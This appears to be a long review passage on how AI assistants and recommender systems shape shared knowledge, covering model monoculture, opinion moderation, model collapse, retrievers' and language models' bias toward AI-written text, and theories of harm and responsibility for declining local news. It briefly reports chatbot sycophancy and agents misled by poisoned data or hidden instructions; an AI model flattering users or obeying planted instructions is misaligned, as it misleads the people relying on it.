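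Choosing a different company's model may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably overstate how far the models share faults, because some events surprise everyone. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors without copying each other. But models from different companies can also have similar preferences. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* found that models from several companies favoured similar kinds of social media posts, and any general preference for AI-written text would also make their selections more alike.

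Some researchers think the dangers of monoculture have been overstated. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss of welfare in one model of a hiring market and concluded that the risk there was not grave. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) address the fear that a shared algorithm will shut some people out of every job. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be left without one whether or not firms share an algorithm, and that one firm may hire the runner-up from another.

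That reply does not apply to creators. When a firm hires someone, other firms can no longer hire that person, but an article that one agent recommends is still available to every other agent. A thousand agents with the same ranking can all send their users to one article, leaving the other writers with no readers. More writers would be read if the agents' rankings differed.

Hedden and Raghavan do accept that monoculture wastes information, because a group of different algorithms can benefit from the "wisdom of crowds" and tries out more unfamiliar options. They suggest a possible remedy, an ensemble, which is a single algorithm that combines the judgments of many, but they are unsure whether this is practical. If each of the 1,000 agents took a majority vote of the same three models, with independent 5% error rates, the vote would be wrong only 0.7% of the time, and on average about seven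 people would be misled instead of 50. When the vote was wrong, all 1,000 agents would still be wrong together, and the improvement would be smaller if the models' errors were correlated.

### Will AI assistants moderate public opinion?

If assistants draw people towards similar answers, the effect on society depends on what those answers are, and some writers expect it to be good. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* published Burn-Murdoch's simulation in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. According to the news site Hvylya, the simulation covered 61 topics from a large American survey. Each chatbot discussed each topic several times with simulated users, half of them with backgrounds based on real Americans' beliefs.

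On average, the chatbots moved users away from the extremes. Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek guided them towards the centre-left. Burn-Murdoch reports that this held even when the chatbot had information about the user's politics. The chatbots' answers also almost never supported conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines, which are over-represented among people who post on social media.

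The philosopher Dan Williams had argued for a similar effect earlier that month in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. As Hvylya summarises his case, companies compete to build accurate models, which pushes the models' answers towards expert opinion. Chatbots can also answer a person's particular doubts without getting tired or condescending, as human experts sometimes do. Kotran adds that the most important customers are businesses such as law firms and banks, which need accurate answers. He cites Pew surveys from 2026 in which a quarter of American adults used chatbots daily and 42% used them to look for information.

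The simulation is weakest in how it estimates the effect of chatbots' responses on people's beliefs. James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist writing in UnHerd (2026), explains that Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's new opinion as 80% of the old one plus 20% of the chatbot's response. The study cited for this weighting tested models instructed to persuade people, and Rosen-Birch argues that it does not support a general shift of 20%.

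The formula also makes moderation very likely. Suppose opinions run from −1 to +1 and a user at 0.9 gets a reply at 0.2. The new opinion is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. If the reply is closer to the user's view, at 0.8, the result is 0.88, still more moderate than before. Only a reply more extreme than the user's own view could make the user more extreme. The simulation is therefore useful evidence about the positions chatbots take, but almost no evidence about how far real people move. Rosen-Birch adds that chatbots' tendency to agree with their users, called sycophancy, makes convergence less likely. Burn-Murdoch reports that the chatbots stayed more moderate than hardline users even when they had information about those users' politics, but simulated conversations may not capture months of use by a real person.

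Critics also dispute the contrast with social media. The blog From Arse to Elbow (2026) argues that social media may have amplified polarization but did not cause it, and that it often exposes people to more viewpoints than traditional media do. Expert views are also not necessarily moderate. For example, experts reject the claim that vaccines cause autism rather than seeking a compromise between the two sides.

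The effect may also be small. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits, because most people will keep following little political news and public opinion is hard to change for long. Williams himself claims an effect only "at the margin", and thinks bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would do much more to weaken right-wing populism.

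Even if the forecast is right, people's views would still converge, as in the example of the 1,000 users. Assistants that repeat experts' views would correct many separate errors at once when the experts are right, but when the experts are wrong, the assistants would spread one error widely and leave fewer people with a reason to question it.

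## How AI-written content feeds back into shared knowledge

An AI assistant's mistake can spread beyond the original conversation. Suppose a language model gives the wrong opening year for a bridge. A travel writer copies the year into an article, a search engine or recommender system shows the article to thousands of readers, and some of them repeat the year in posts and reviews. Later, a company collects text from the web to train its next model. The wrong year now appears on a dozen pages that look independent but all trace back to one answer. The new model is more likely to repeat the error, and anyone who checks the year online will find many pages that agree with it.

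People can break this loop at several points. The writer may look up the year, a reader may complain, or the company may filter its training data. The simplest way to compare the spread of errors with their correction is

distortion next round = k × distortion now + e,

where e is the new error that enters in each round and k is how much of the existing distortion carries over after copying and correction. With e = 1 and no distortion at the start, k = 0.5 gives 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and eventually settles at 2. With k = 0.9 it settles at 10. The general formula is e/(1 − k), which applies only while k is below 1. If k is 1 or more, distortion grows without limit.

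When k is close to 1, slightly better correction greatly reduces the final distortion. Lowering k from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts it from 10 to 5, the same reduction as halving the number of new errors.

### A model of society and AI retraining

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, separate the distortion in what people believe from the distortion in what AI systems produce. They measure both as a distance from the truth. Once differences between individuals have faded, their model comes down to two equations:

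society next round = m × society now + b × AI now

AI next round = γ × AI now + (1 − γ) × society now

The first equation describes people learning from one another and from AI. The second describes retraining, with γ as the weight on earlier data. The other two coefficients are

m = (1 − δ)(1 − μ)α and b = (1 − δ)μ(1 − κ),

where:

- μ is the share of people's information that comes from AI.
- α is how strongly distortion is amplified as people pass it on.
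- δ is the share of distortion that people remove by checking or forget.
- κ is the share of the AI's distortion that a regulator filters out before it reaches anyone.

If the AI never retrains, its distortion stays constant, and the first equation is the one-line model with k = m. Society's distortion then settles at b/(1 − m) times the AI's, provided m is below 1. If the AI does retrain, the outcome depends on whether that ratio is above or below 1. When it is above 1, society ends up more distorted than the AI, so the AI gets worse by learning from society and then makes society worse in turn. When it is below 1, retraining improves the AI and the distortion dies out. The condition for stability is therefore m + b < 1. As long as the weight on old data, γ, is below 1, it affects how fast the distortion grows or shrinks, but not which of the two happens.

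The table uses invented values, with α = 1.2, δ = 0.1 and no filter unless stated.

| Share of information from AI | m | b | Society's distortion if the AI never retrains | Result if the AI retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 0.05 | Grows without limit | Grows, whatever the filter |
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.18 | 1.32 times the AI's | Grows unless the filter removes more than 24% |
| 50% | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.98 times the AI's | Dies out without a filter |

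In this example, relying more on AI makes society more stable, because AI content replaces gossip that the network would have amplified, and the equations do not multiply AI content by α when it enters. Bos and Bosi conclude nearly the opposite, that the filter needed rises with AI's share wherever society would be stable without AI. But in that case m + b is below 1 for every share of AI, so their equations require no filter. Their conclusion could still hold if platforms amplified AI-written content more than human posts, a possibility the model leaves out.

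When people mostly listen to others like themselves, false beliefs survive longer within each group, although the condition for long-run stability does not change. When a small core of platforms and popular accounts reaches everyone but takes information from few others, errors that start in the core have most of the long-run influence. A regulator with a fixed budget then does better by filtering the core than by filtering everyone equally.

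In Bos and Bosi's model, people also choose how much effort to put into checking. Checking is more rewarding when a person's neighbours check too, and more checking raises δ. Effort falls as AI content becomes more common or more distorted, but this follows from an assumption that poor AI content makes checking less rewarding. Bos and Bosi also say that people with central positions check more, but each person's attention shares add up to one, so the equations give everyone the same effort.

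These results are theorems about a set of equations. Bos and Bosi leave measuring exposure and influence in real networks to later work, so nobody can yet say which side of the threshold any society is on. The equations are also approximations for small distortions. "Growing without limit" therefore means that small errors stop dying out, and the model cannot be used to predict how bad the distortion would eventually get.

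### Model collapse and the case for keeping old data

Training can degrade knowledge even without a social network. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output get worse with each generation. Collapse is most severe when each model trains only on the previous model's output.

Suppose a collection of 100 sentences includes one about a rare disease. A model learns the collection perfectly and writes 100 new sentences by drawing from it at random. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, a model trained only on the new sentences cannot recover the missing fact. When each model trains only on the previous model's sentences, the disease disappears within ten generations in more than 80% of runs. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes rare events and unusual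 language as what models lose first.

Errors come from sampling but also, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026), from limits on what a model can represent and imperfections in how it learns. All three kinds of error can accumulate over generations.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and co-workers responded that collapse can be avoided if new synthetic data is added to the original data instead of replacing it. In the example, the sentence about the disease would then stay in the collection permanently.

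When models train on the output of earlier models, keeping the older data limits how much error builds up. Suppose each model estimates an average, each batch of data adds a sampling error with a variance of 1, and each new batch comes from the latest model. If every model trains only on the latest batch, the errors add up, and the variance reaches 10 after ten generations. If every model trains on all the batches so far, each new batch is a smaller share of the data (half for the second, a third for the third), so its error adds less. The variance is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which comes to 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65.

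Keeping the old data stops the error from growing, but the synthetic batches have added nothing useful. Ten batches of real data would have brought the variance down to 0.1. Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) uses the word for a model that does much worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. Other researchers use it only for models that keep getting worse.

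### Where the debate stands in 2026

Researchers now largely agree about the extremes. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable when synthetic data fully replaces real data, and finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. Researchers disagree more about mixtures of the two. Xie and Hu warn that a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, that larger models are more prone to it, and that recovery is nearly impossible. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can be harmful, but also cites work suggesting that many catastrophic scenarios assume unrealistic training set-ups.

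The 0.1% result conflicts less with the optimistic view than it seems to. It shows that a model can stop improving as it gets more data, which is a problem for a company that hopes to improve its models with more text from the web. It doesn't show that the model becomes useless.

Developers can also select the synthetic data they use. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), each round adds examples aimed at the current model's weaknesses, and a strong labeller supplies verified answers. The same base model is then retrained on all the verified data so far. Unlike copying a model's unchecked output, this adds information from outside the loop.

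Such remedies suit a laboratory better than the open web. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that they assume that whoever trains the model controls the loop, knows which model produced the data, or has correct labels. A company that collects a billion web pages may meet none of these conditions.

The web also contains text from many models, but most of the theory covers a single model that learns from its own output. Wu and colleagues represent models as points in a network, with an arrow from one to another if the second learns from the first. They count natural data and models that no longer change as stable sources. They prove that a model collapses if it learns from models that have no path back to any stable source.

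Access to real data therefore does not always prevent a model from collapsing. Suppose company A trains its model on a library's archive and on the output of company B's model, which trains only on its own output. B's errors accumulate without limit, and A's model keeps learning them and collapses too. If B also used the archive, neither model would collapse, however many rounds of training followed. The theory assumes that A accepts whatever B supplies, but in practice A could also protect its model by filtering B's output.

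### Do search systems prefer AI-written text?

Most people see only the pages that software selects for them. If that software favours AI-written text, that text will feed back into shared knowledge more than its share of the web suggests. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all articles on a subject are AI-written and a search engine shows each one 1.5 times as often as a human-written article. AI articles then get 60% of the views. If each new round of articles matches the mix people saw in the previous round, the AI share of views rises to 69% in the next round and 77% in the one after.

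Source bias is a preference for AI-written text over human text with the same meaning. Dai and co-workers first reported it in retrievers, the programs that find relevant passages for a search query. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) reproduced the result with four retrievers and tested whether it depended on training. They mixed human passages with versions rewritten by the language model Llama 2 and measured how often each retriever ranked a relevant passage of each kind first.

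The table compares two retrievers before and after supervised training on example queries paired with relevant passages. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Retriever and questions | Before: human text | Before: AI text | After: human text | After: AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, scientific claims | 27.7 | 22.7 | 24.0 | 31.0 |
| Contriever, general questions | 23.5 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 32.5 |
| E5, scientific claims | 5.3 | 20.3 | 26.0 | 32.7 |
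| E5, general questions | 33.2 | 19.7 | 26.1 | 35.1 |

Before this training, the retrievers had no consistent preference, and Contriever favoured human text on both sets of questions. Afterwards, both favoured AI text every time. The original finding therefore holds for retrievers trained in the usual way, but not for retrievers in general.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reached the same conclusion with 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI text on every dataset, though not always significantly. The preference ranged from 0.01 to 0.34, on a scale where 1 means AI text fills all of the top five places. The other eight retrievers gave mixed results. One of them, SimCSE, favoured human text on 13 of the 14 datasets, but favoured AI text on 13 after the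 researchers trained it on relevance labels.

Huang and colleagues think retrievers learn a shortcut from their training labels. Passages labeled relevant tend to have more predictable wording and slightly more specific vocabulary than other passages, and so does AI-written text. But these features correlated only weakly with the retrievers' scores (no stronger than 0.033). *Perplexity Trap* (2025) also attributes source bias to predictable wording, whereas Xion and Nejdl found that a measure of predictability taken from the retrievers themselves matched relevance little better than chance. The evidence that training causes the bias is much stronger than the evidence about which text features are responsible.

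If training causes the bias, engineers can reduce it. Huang and colleagues did so by choosing training examples whose relevant and irrelevant passages were more similar in style and by removing part of the retriever's internal representation of each passage. Older keyword search does not have the same consistent bias, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

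### Do language models prefer AI-written text?

Assistants that choose for their users add a second stage of selection. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five language models choose between two products, two academic papers or two films. Both options in each pair were the same item, described once by a person and once by a language model. The table shows how often each group chose the option described by GPT-4.

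| Description | Chosen by language models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| Product advertisement | 89% | 36% |
| Paper abstract | 78% | 61% |
| Film summary | 70% | 58% |

The people also preferred GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, so some of the models' preference may reflect better writing. The gap between the models' and people's preferences was largest for products, where people preferred the human version. There was no gap for film summaries by the older GPT-3.5. The human figures, which Laurito and colleagues call preliminary, come from only 13 research assistants, six for each type of text. After Yu and co-workers criticised the study, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) argued in *Reply to Yu et al* that the human texts were a fair comparison because sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and academics take great care over abstracts.

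*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed the same data to test whether models favour their own writing or AI writing in general. Across 21,828 choices, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than the general pattern predicted (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The re-analysis confirms the shared preference in the original data, but it isn't a replication with new data, and the models are several generations old. Many choices also depended on which text came first. Because the models saw each pair in both orders, this order effect tends to pull the results towards 50% and may hide part of the preference.

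Other studies do report that models favour their own output. An early version of *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), put models' bias towards CVs they had written at 68% to 88%. Xu and colleagues have since revised the paper. If models all prefer the same AI-polished style, it will succeed with every assistant, and creators will be under more pressure to adopt it. If each model prefers its own style, text tailored to one assistant may do badly with another.

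People also have biases. In the health study *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, human judges had 2.65 times the odds of giving a higher rating when an answer was written by a person. For AI judges, the figure ranged from 0.79 to 1.66 when an answer came from their own model family. Replacing AI selectors with people would therefore change the bias but might not remove it.

### The supply of human knowledge

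The remedies for model collapse depend on a supply of reliable human knowledge, and AI may also reduce that supply. When a programmer asks a question on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, others can read, correct and learn from the exchange, but asking a chatbot usually leaves no public record. Someone who gets a fact from an assistant may never visit the Wikipedia article it came from, and so never notice an error there or become an editor. A news publisher whose reporting appears in an AI summary still has to pay the reporter, but may lose visits that would have brought in advertising money or subscriptions.

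Bos and Bosi cite Burtch and colleagues (2024) as evidence that AI is already reducing participation in online knowledge communities. They also describe a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which AI agents discourage people from learning for themselves, which weakens the growth of collective knowledge.

It is hard to tell how much of any decline is due to AI. Suppose that daily questions on a site fall from 1,000 to 600 on subjects that chatbots handle well, and from 1,000 to 800 on subjects they handle badly. If both would have followed the same trend without AI, then AI has reduced questions on the first set by a quarter, from 800 to 600. The raw fall of 40% would overstate AI's effect. If chatbots also reduced questions on the second set, the comparison would understate the effect. Traffic figures for publishers and encyclopedias need a similar comparison, because readers may also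 be moving to video or losing interest in the news.

How much knowledge is lost when people contribute less depends on which questions go unasked. Little would be lost if the site had already answered them many times, but future models would have less to learn from if the questions were about new software or a recent medical finding. Counts of questions and visits do not distinguish between these cases.

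A growing share of what publishers produce is written by AI. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of US news articles.

### Recording where knowledge came from

Marchal and colleagues at Google discuss AI agents that pursue knowledge on their own and change what others can know. They name three main risks for individuals. People may lose the habit of reasoning and asking their own questions. Poisoned data or hidden instructions may lead agents to misinform people or cause physical harm, for example when guiding a blind person. An agent that always takes the shortest route to an answer may also remove the chance discoveries and unfamiliar views that people encounter when they search for themselves.

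The risks to society arise because many agents read one another's work. In one scenario, an agent preparing a market report finds a fictional story about a company's collapse on social media and reports it as news. Other agents then spread the report. Agents that can trade might even help cause the collapse. Agents could also create a false consensus, as coordinated personas might, until nobody knows how to check a claim. The other two risks are that people come to depend on agents in fields they no longer understand, and that a monoculture develops in how people gather and judge evidence.

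Some proposed remedies would track where content came from. Each agent would carry a secure digital credential that identifies its owner or developer and the model it runs on. A signed provenance chain would record who made the content, with what tools and on whose authority. When one agent asked another for information, both would log the request, the answer and the sources behind it. If two agents disagreed, a third could examine the logs.

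In the bridge example, such a chain could show that a dozen pages all got the year from one AI answer. A reader could then treat them as one source, and a company could count them once in its training data. The company would also know more about who or what had written each page, which would help with the problem that *SynthSentry* identifies.

Even a complete record of who or what made a piece of content would not show whether its claims are true. Marchal and colleagues note that much AI-generated content is sound, while a real photograph can mislead out of context. Existing watermarks mostly show only that AI made something, and they miss content that nobody tagged. Detailed records of authorship could also be used for surveillance, and someone who publishes evidence of corruption, for example, may have good reason to stay anonymous.

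They therefore also want to protect human sources. They propose "knowledge sanctuaries", collections of scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have checked and that libraries, universities and similar institutions maintain. In Wu and colleagues' terms, these could serve as stable sources for many models at once. They also propose supporting journalists, editors and librarians, improving how people are taught to question AI output, and keeping public records of corrections to AI systems.

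Marchal and colleagues have not tested this system, and each part of it has a drawback. A collection that people check by hand will grow slowly and omit some recent or local knowledge. Someone must also decide what belongs in it, and standards of evidence and authority differ between cultures. If every company relied on the same few sanctuaries, a mistake in one would reach every model.

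## Who is wronged and who is responsible

The local papers in the earlier example closed although nobody had lied, cheated or broken a promise. A ranking model that swapped one local story a day for a national one cut their daily views from two million to one million, below the 1.4 million they needed. Suppose the platform makes the same change gradually over two years. The papers first stop sending a reporter to the courts, then stop covering the town council, and finally close. If the closures were a wrong and not just bad luck, someone was wronged and someone else should be held responsible.

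### Utility, rights, harm and risk

Milano and colleagues sort the people with a stake in recommendations into four groups. They also sort the moral effects of a recommendation by whether it affects someone's utility (roughly, how well off they are) or their rights, and by whether it harms them immediately or exposes them to a risk of harm. The last column applies this scheme to society in the local-news case.

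| Kind of effect | Their example | Local news |
|---|---|---|
| Utility, immediate harm | Inaccurate recommendations | Residents know less about court cases and planning decisions |
| Utility, exposure to risk | Testing versions of a system on users | If the council overpays a contractor, nobody may notice |
| Rights, immediate harm | Unfair treatment | Small towns lose their coverage while the capital keeps its own |
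| Rights, exposure to risk | Leaks of sensitive information | Voters may be unable to hold the council to account |

Much of the damage to society is increased risk. A council that no reporter covers may still be honest, so anyone looking for injured people might find very few for years.

Milano and colleagues then analyse only effects on utility, because designers find consequences easier to build into software. They don't claim that consequences are all that matters morally. In the local-news case, if voters have a right to the information they need to judge their representatives, a calculation of utility could justify overriding that right to make a million feeds slightly more enjoyable.

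### Adding up everyone's interests

Their main finding is that recommender systems designed for several groups follow neoclassical welfare economics, which treats people as better off when they get what they prefer and infers their preferences from their choices. These systems then weigh the groups against one another through a kind of arithmetic.

Suppose each of the million readers gets one cent's worth of extra enjoyment a day from the national story, and the papers lose half a cent for each of the million lost views. Readers gain $10,000 a day and the papers lose $5,000, so the change looks like an improvement counting only these two groups. If each of the region's million residents would also pay three cents a day to have reporters watching the council, losing that coverage costs another $30,000 a day, and the change looks like a serious mistake. It does more harm than good if residents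 value the coverage at more than half a cent a day each, but click data doesn't measure what they would pay.

In *Evaluating recommender systems*, Milano identifies two problems with such sums. The individuation problem is that the people a recommendation affects may not match the people the system represents. A family may share one account, and a resident with no account doesn't appear at all. There is also no obvious place to stop counting who is affected, since recommending one song can make a whole genre more popular and gradually change a culture. The aggregation problem is that there may be no neutral way to compare different groups' interests. The example measures enjoyment, a publisher's income and an honest council in cents, but they have no common unit.

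Milano and colleagues reply that systems built solely for users have the same problems. Such a system can also mistake a family for one person. It often serves other interests without disclosing them, as when an online shop promotes less popular products that its own model rates as less relevant to the customer. Naming the groups at least lets others challenge the trade-offs. Designers should also say which groups they left out and why. This is a good argument for openness, but a designer can't use it to decide whether council coverage is worth three cents or a tenth of a cent.

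Preferences are also an unreliable guide to welfare. People may choose sugary snacks over fruit although they care about their health, and their choices depend on how someone presents the options. The hardest case is a recommender that changes what people want. If it shows residents no stories about the council for two years, they may stop missing them. A calculation of their loss based on their new preferences would come out close to zero because those preferences had changed so much.

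One response is to estimate what people would choose if they were consistent and well informed, which philosophers call "laundering" their preferences. Milano and colleagues doubt that this is feasible with so many options, and the approach could be criticized as paternalistic. They point out that every way of presenting options influences people, so they recommend auditing that influence and explaining recommendations to users.

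Milano concludes that recommender systems should be judged from the viewpoint of a social planner, the imaginary figure in economics who arranges things for the good of all. The comparison fits because a recommender system distributes attention and income among large groups of people. But a real planner would need authority to do this, and it is not obvious that a platform's customers have given the platform any.

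### Single interactions and what they add up to

Political philosophers distinguish two ways of criticising a practice. Interactional critics look at dealings between particular parties and ask whether anyone has a complaint that is valid on its own. A patient whose doctor lies to them has such a complaint, whatever other people think. Structural critics look at the arrangement that many such dealings produce, including how it distributes power, knowledge and money.

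The local-news case gives very little basis for interactional criticism, because no reader had a right to a second local story and no publisher had a right to exposure. The structural criticism is that the region depends on one company's ranking rule to learn about its own government, although nobody there chose that arrangement.

There can also be a structural objection to political persuasion when each individual has little to complain about. Suppose a targeted message has a 1 in 200 chance of changing a person's vote. Each recipient has only a mild complaint, but sending the message to a million voters would change about 5,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. The structural objection is to anyone having that much power, even if they never use it.

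The distinction also affects how people can settle such disputes. A complaint about being deceived is valid even if the majority rejects it. Structural criticism, however, depends on winning others' agreement, because no individual is entitled to a particular distribution of knowledge across society, and people have to decide together which one they want.

### How sensible choices run down a common good

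Individual readers in the example have little reason to protect the papers, even though each values council coverage at three cents a day and gains only one cent from the national story. One reader's choice will almost certainly not decide whether the papers survive, so each reader does better by choosing the national story, whatever the others do. When everyone does so, each gains one cent and loses three. The two creators who both turned to sensational posts were in the same position.

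Economists call this a public-goods problem. Council coverage benefits every resident, including those who never read it, because officials behave more carefully when a reporter may be listening. Since nobody can be excluded from that benefit, everyone has a reason to let others pay for it. Unlike a common pasture, shared knowledge is not depleted by use, but individual choices can reduce the attention, money and effort that keep it accurate and up to date.

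Milano and colleagues describe a similar conflict within recommender systems. Recommending a new item helps the system learn what to recommend to later users, but the current user would usually do better with a safe choice. If the system always chose what was best for the current user, everyone's recommendations could get worse.

Their example from the music industry shows how a payment rule can affect what a culture produces. As they describe it, Spotify pooled its subscribers' fees and divided the artists' share by the number of streams. Suppose Ana and Ben each pay $10, Ana plays a folk singer 10 times, and Ben plays a pop star 90 times. Leaving out Spotify's own share, the singer gets $2 and the star gets $18, so $8 of Ana's money goes to someone she never plays. If each subscriber's fee went only to the artists they played, the singer and the star would each get $10. Critics argued that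 the pooled system made it harder for niche musicians to earn a living, though subscribers like Ana and Ben contributed to this only by listening to music.

### When people cannot see what others see

People can object together to a structure only if they can find out about it. Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues, in *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, argue that personalisation prevents them from finding out. Advertising regulators have relied on complaints, many of them from people who were not at risk themselves. A financial adviser might report an advertisement for a fraudulent tax scheme, or a teacher might report one that preys on teenagers' worries about their bodies. They could do this because they saw the same advertisements as the people at risk. When software targets the tax scheme advertisement at people in debt, the adviser doesn't see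 it and so can't report it.

They call this loss of shared context epistemic fragmentation. It differs from a filter bubble because someone whose own feed contains every shade of opinion may still not know what a neighbour sees. It harms people as citizens by making it harder for them to look out for one another and to help govern the system.

Omissions are especially hard to contest. In the local-news case, residents can't report a story that never appeared, and they can't tell whether their neighbours have lost it too. When a printed newspaper stopped covering the council, every reader could see that it had. *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* connects fragmentation with a further wrong, in which people can't make sense of important parts of their own experience. Residents who never compare feeds might each conclude that nothing much happens in their town.

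Milano, Mittelstadt and their co-authors developed the argument about advertisements but think it applies to personalised information generally. It probably applies less to popular public posts than to advertisements and omissions, because people copy, quote and argue about popular posts.

### Hostile environments and displaced trust

Some philosophers judge platforms as environments for finding things out. In *A Place of very Arduous interfaces*, Marin (2024) discusses epistemically hostile environments, an idea she takes from Heather Battaly and C. Thi Nguyen. Nguyen defines an environment as hostile if its features defeat people's honest efforts to reach the truth, whether or not anyone intended this. Clickbait and endless scrolling may qualify because they exploit weaknesses in how people think and pay attention.

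Marin doubts that the label fits whole platforms. A person who opens an app for fun isn't searching for truth, so the app can't defeat that search, and others learn a great deal from the same app. Platforms also mix true and false information, and people can usually get information elsewhere. She accepts that platforms would need to be more reliable if they were the only source of some kind of information. The closure of a local newspaper can create that situation. A careless neighbourhood group on social media is one source among several while the paper exists, but may be the only place to read about the council after it closes. The platform can therefore become more hostile without any change in the group itself.

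She also asks how well knowledge passes from one environment to another. In her example, an untrained carer notices that a patient seems unwell. The exchange works if doctors translate the observation into medical terms and act on it, rather than ignoring it because it sounds naive. By the same test, a feed fails if it shows a carefully checked newspaper report as a screenshot without the author, the source or the later correction.

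An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute treats false and hateful posts as symptoms of a deeper problem. Societies have developed processes for deciding what to believe, such as peer review, court proceedings and journalists' rules about sources. The Associated Press, for example, allows anonymous sources only under extra conditions, including a manager's approval. The essay calls a process sound if it serves its purpose. Ranking by votes may be a sound way to find good jokes but a poor way to find the number of casualties in a distant war. Engagement ranking is designed to hold attention, so it promotes true posts only incidentally.

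On this view, deleting bad posts will not solve the problem, because the ranking will keep promoting more of them. The harm is greatest when ranking replaces a process that worked better, as when the local paper closes. The essay makes a good case that the two processes have different aims, but it doesn't measure how much trust has moved from one to the other. It also compares platforms' actual behaviour with journalism's stated standards, which newspapers don't always meet.

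### The rival view: a risk to each person's autonomy

Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that much of the wrong lies in what platforms do to individual users. His example is Alice, who sees photographs of friends at parties, grows unhappy with her quiet evenings, and buys concert tickets from an advertisement that appears just then. The software showed it at that moment because people like her tend to click on such advertisements in the evening.

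According to Graff, an autonomous person can act for good reasons and makes choices that fit her longer-term plans. False or misleading posts threaten a person's ability to act for good reasons. Alice's feed threatens the fit between her choices and her plans if, for example, it repeatedly tempts her to go out on evenings she had set aside for learning French.

Many critics would call this manipulation, which usually requires intent. Graff finds intent hard to establish here because companies control their public statements carefully, no single employee need have intended the result, and few people agree that an algorithm can intend anything. He therefore treats the wrong as a kind of negligence. Influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the company could refrain from it. Similarly, someone who exposes people to asbestos wrongs them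 even if nobody can prove that it caused a particular cancer.

Other philosophers object that people often act on poor reasons anyway. Graff answers that autonomy comes in degrees and that software aimed at individual weaknesses adds to the ordinary risks. His answer is partly empirical, and he leaves a full review of the evidence to later work.

Graff's view explains why Alice herself has a complaint better than the structural view does. It is weaker on local news, where the victims include residents without accounts, whose choices no feed has influenced. Graff could reply that voters who know nothing about the council can't act for good reasons. But then anyone who fails to supply useful information might count as a threat to autonomy, which makes the view much too broad.

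### Are the harms overstated?

Sceptics doubt that the harm is so great. Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook experiment and the tests of slanted video recommendations found little or no change in people's opinions, and Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter had no measurable effect. Even the paper on epistemic fragmentation accepts that filter bubbles may polarise people less than researchers once thought. Exaggerated warnings could also do harm, because people who believe software has brainwashed their opponents have less reason to listen to them.

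This evidence is a good reason to doubt that feeds control what people think. It has less bearing on the local-news case, because the experiments measured people's attitudes, not the survival of institutions. But the lack of a test does not show that the harm is real. Anyone who says that ranking is closing local papers has to rule out other causes, such as lost advertising or a general decline in interest.

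### Responsibility without fault

In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) uses the term "distributed moral actions" for good or bad results of actions that are each morally neutral. In related work, he attributes such results to the "invisible hand" of interactions among many agents, some of which may not be human.

Ordinary ideas about blame don't fit these cases well, because separate actions can combine to cause harm that nobody intended. A company wants to make its feed livelier, and a reader wants to relax for ten minutes. If their actions together help to close a newspaper, that doesn't mean either of them intended it. If we hold people responsible only for what they intend, we will conclude that nobody is responsible for the closure.

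Floridi instead starts with whatever the actions affect. In the local-news case, the papers might be solvent, cutting staff or closed, and most people would agree which of these states is best. The next step is to trace which agents helped move the papers from one state to another. Each of those agents is fully responsible, whatever it intended, unless there is reason to make an exception.

The proposal adapts ideas from neural network training, law and logic. Engineers train a neural network by passing the error in its output back through the layers to adjust the connections. Under strict liability, someone can be liable without being at fault. Common knowledge is what everyone knows, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. Floridi is less interested in punishing individuals than in getting groups to interact in ways that do less harm.

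Floridi's rule is most persuasive when several companies contribute to the same result. Suppose the papers get their two million daily views through four platforms, and each platform's new ranking removes 250,000 of them, leaving one million. If any one platform had kept its old ranking, the papers would have had 1.25 million, still short of the 1.4 million they need. Each company can truthfully say that doing so would not have saved the papers. If that were a good excuse, it would excuse all four companies, but Floridi's rule holds them all responsible.

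### Control, foresight and profit

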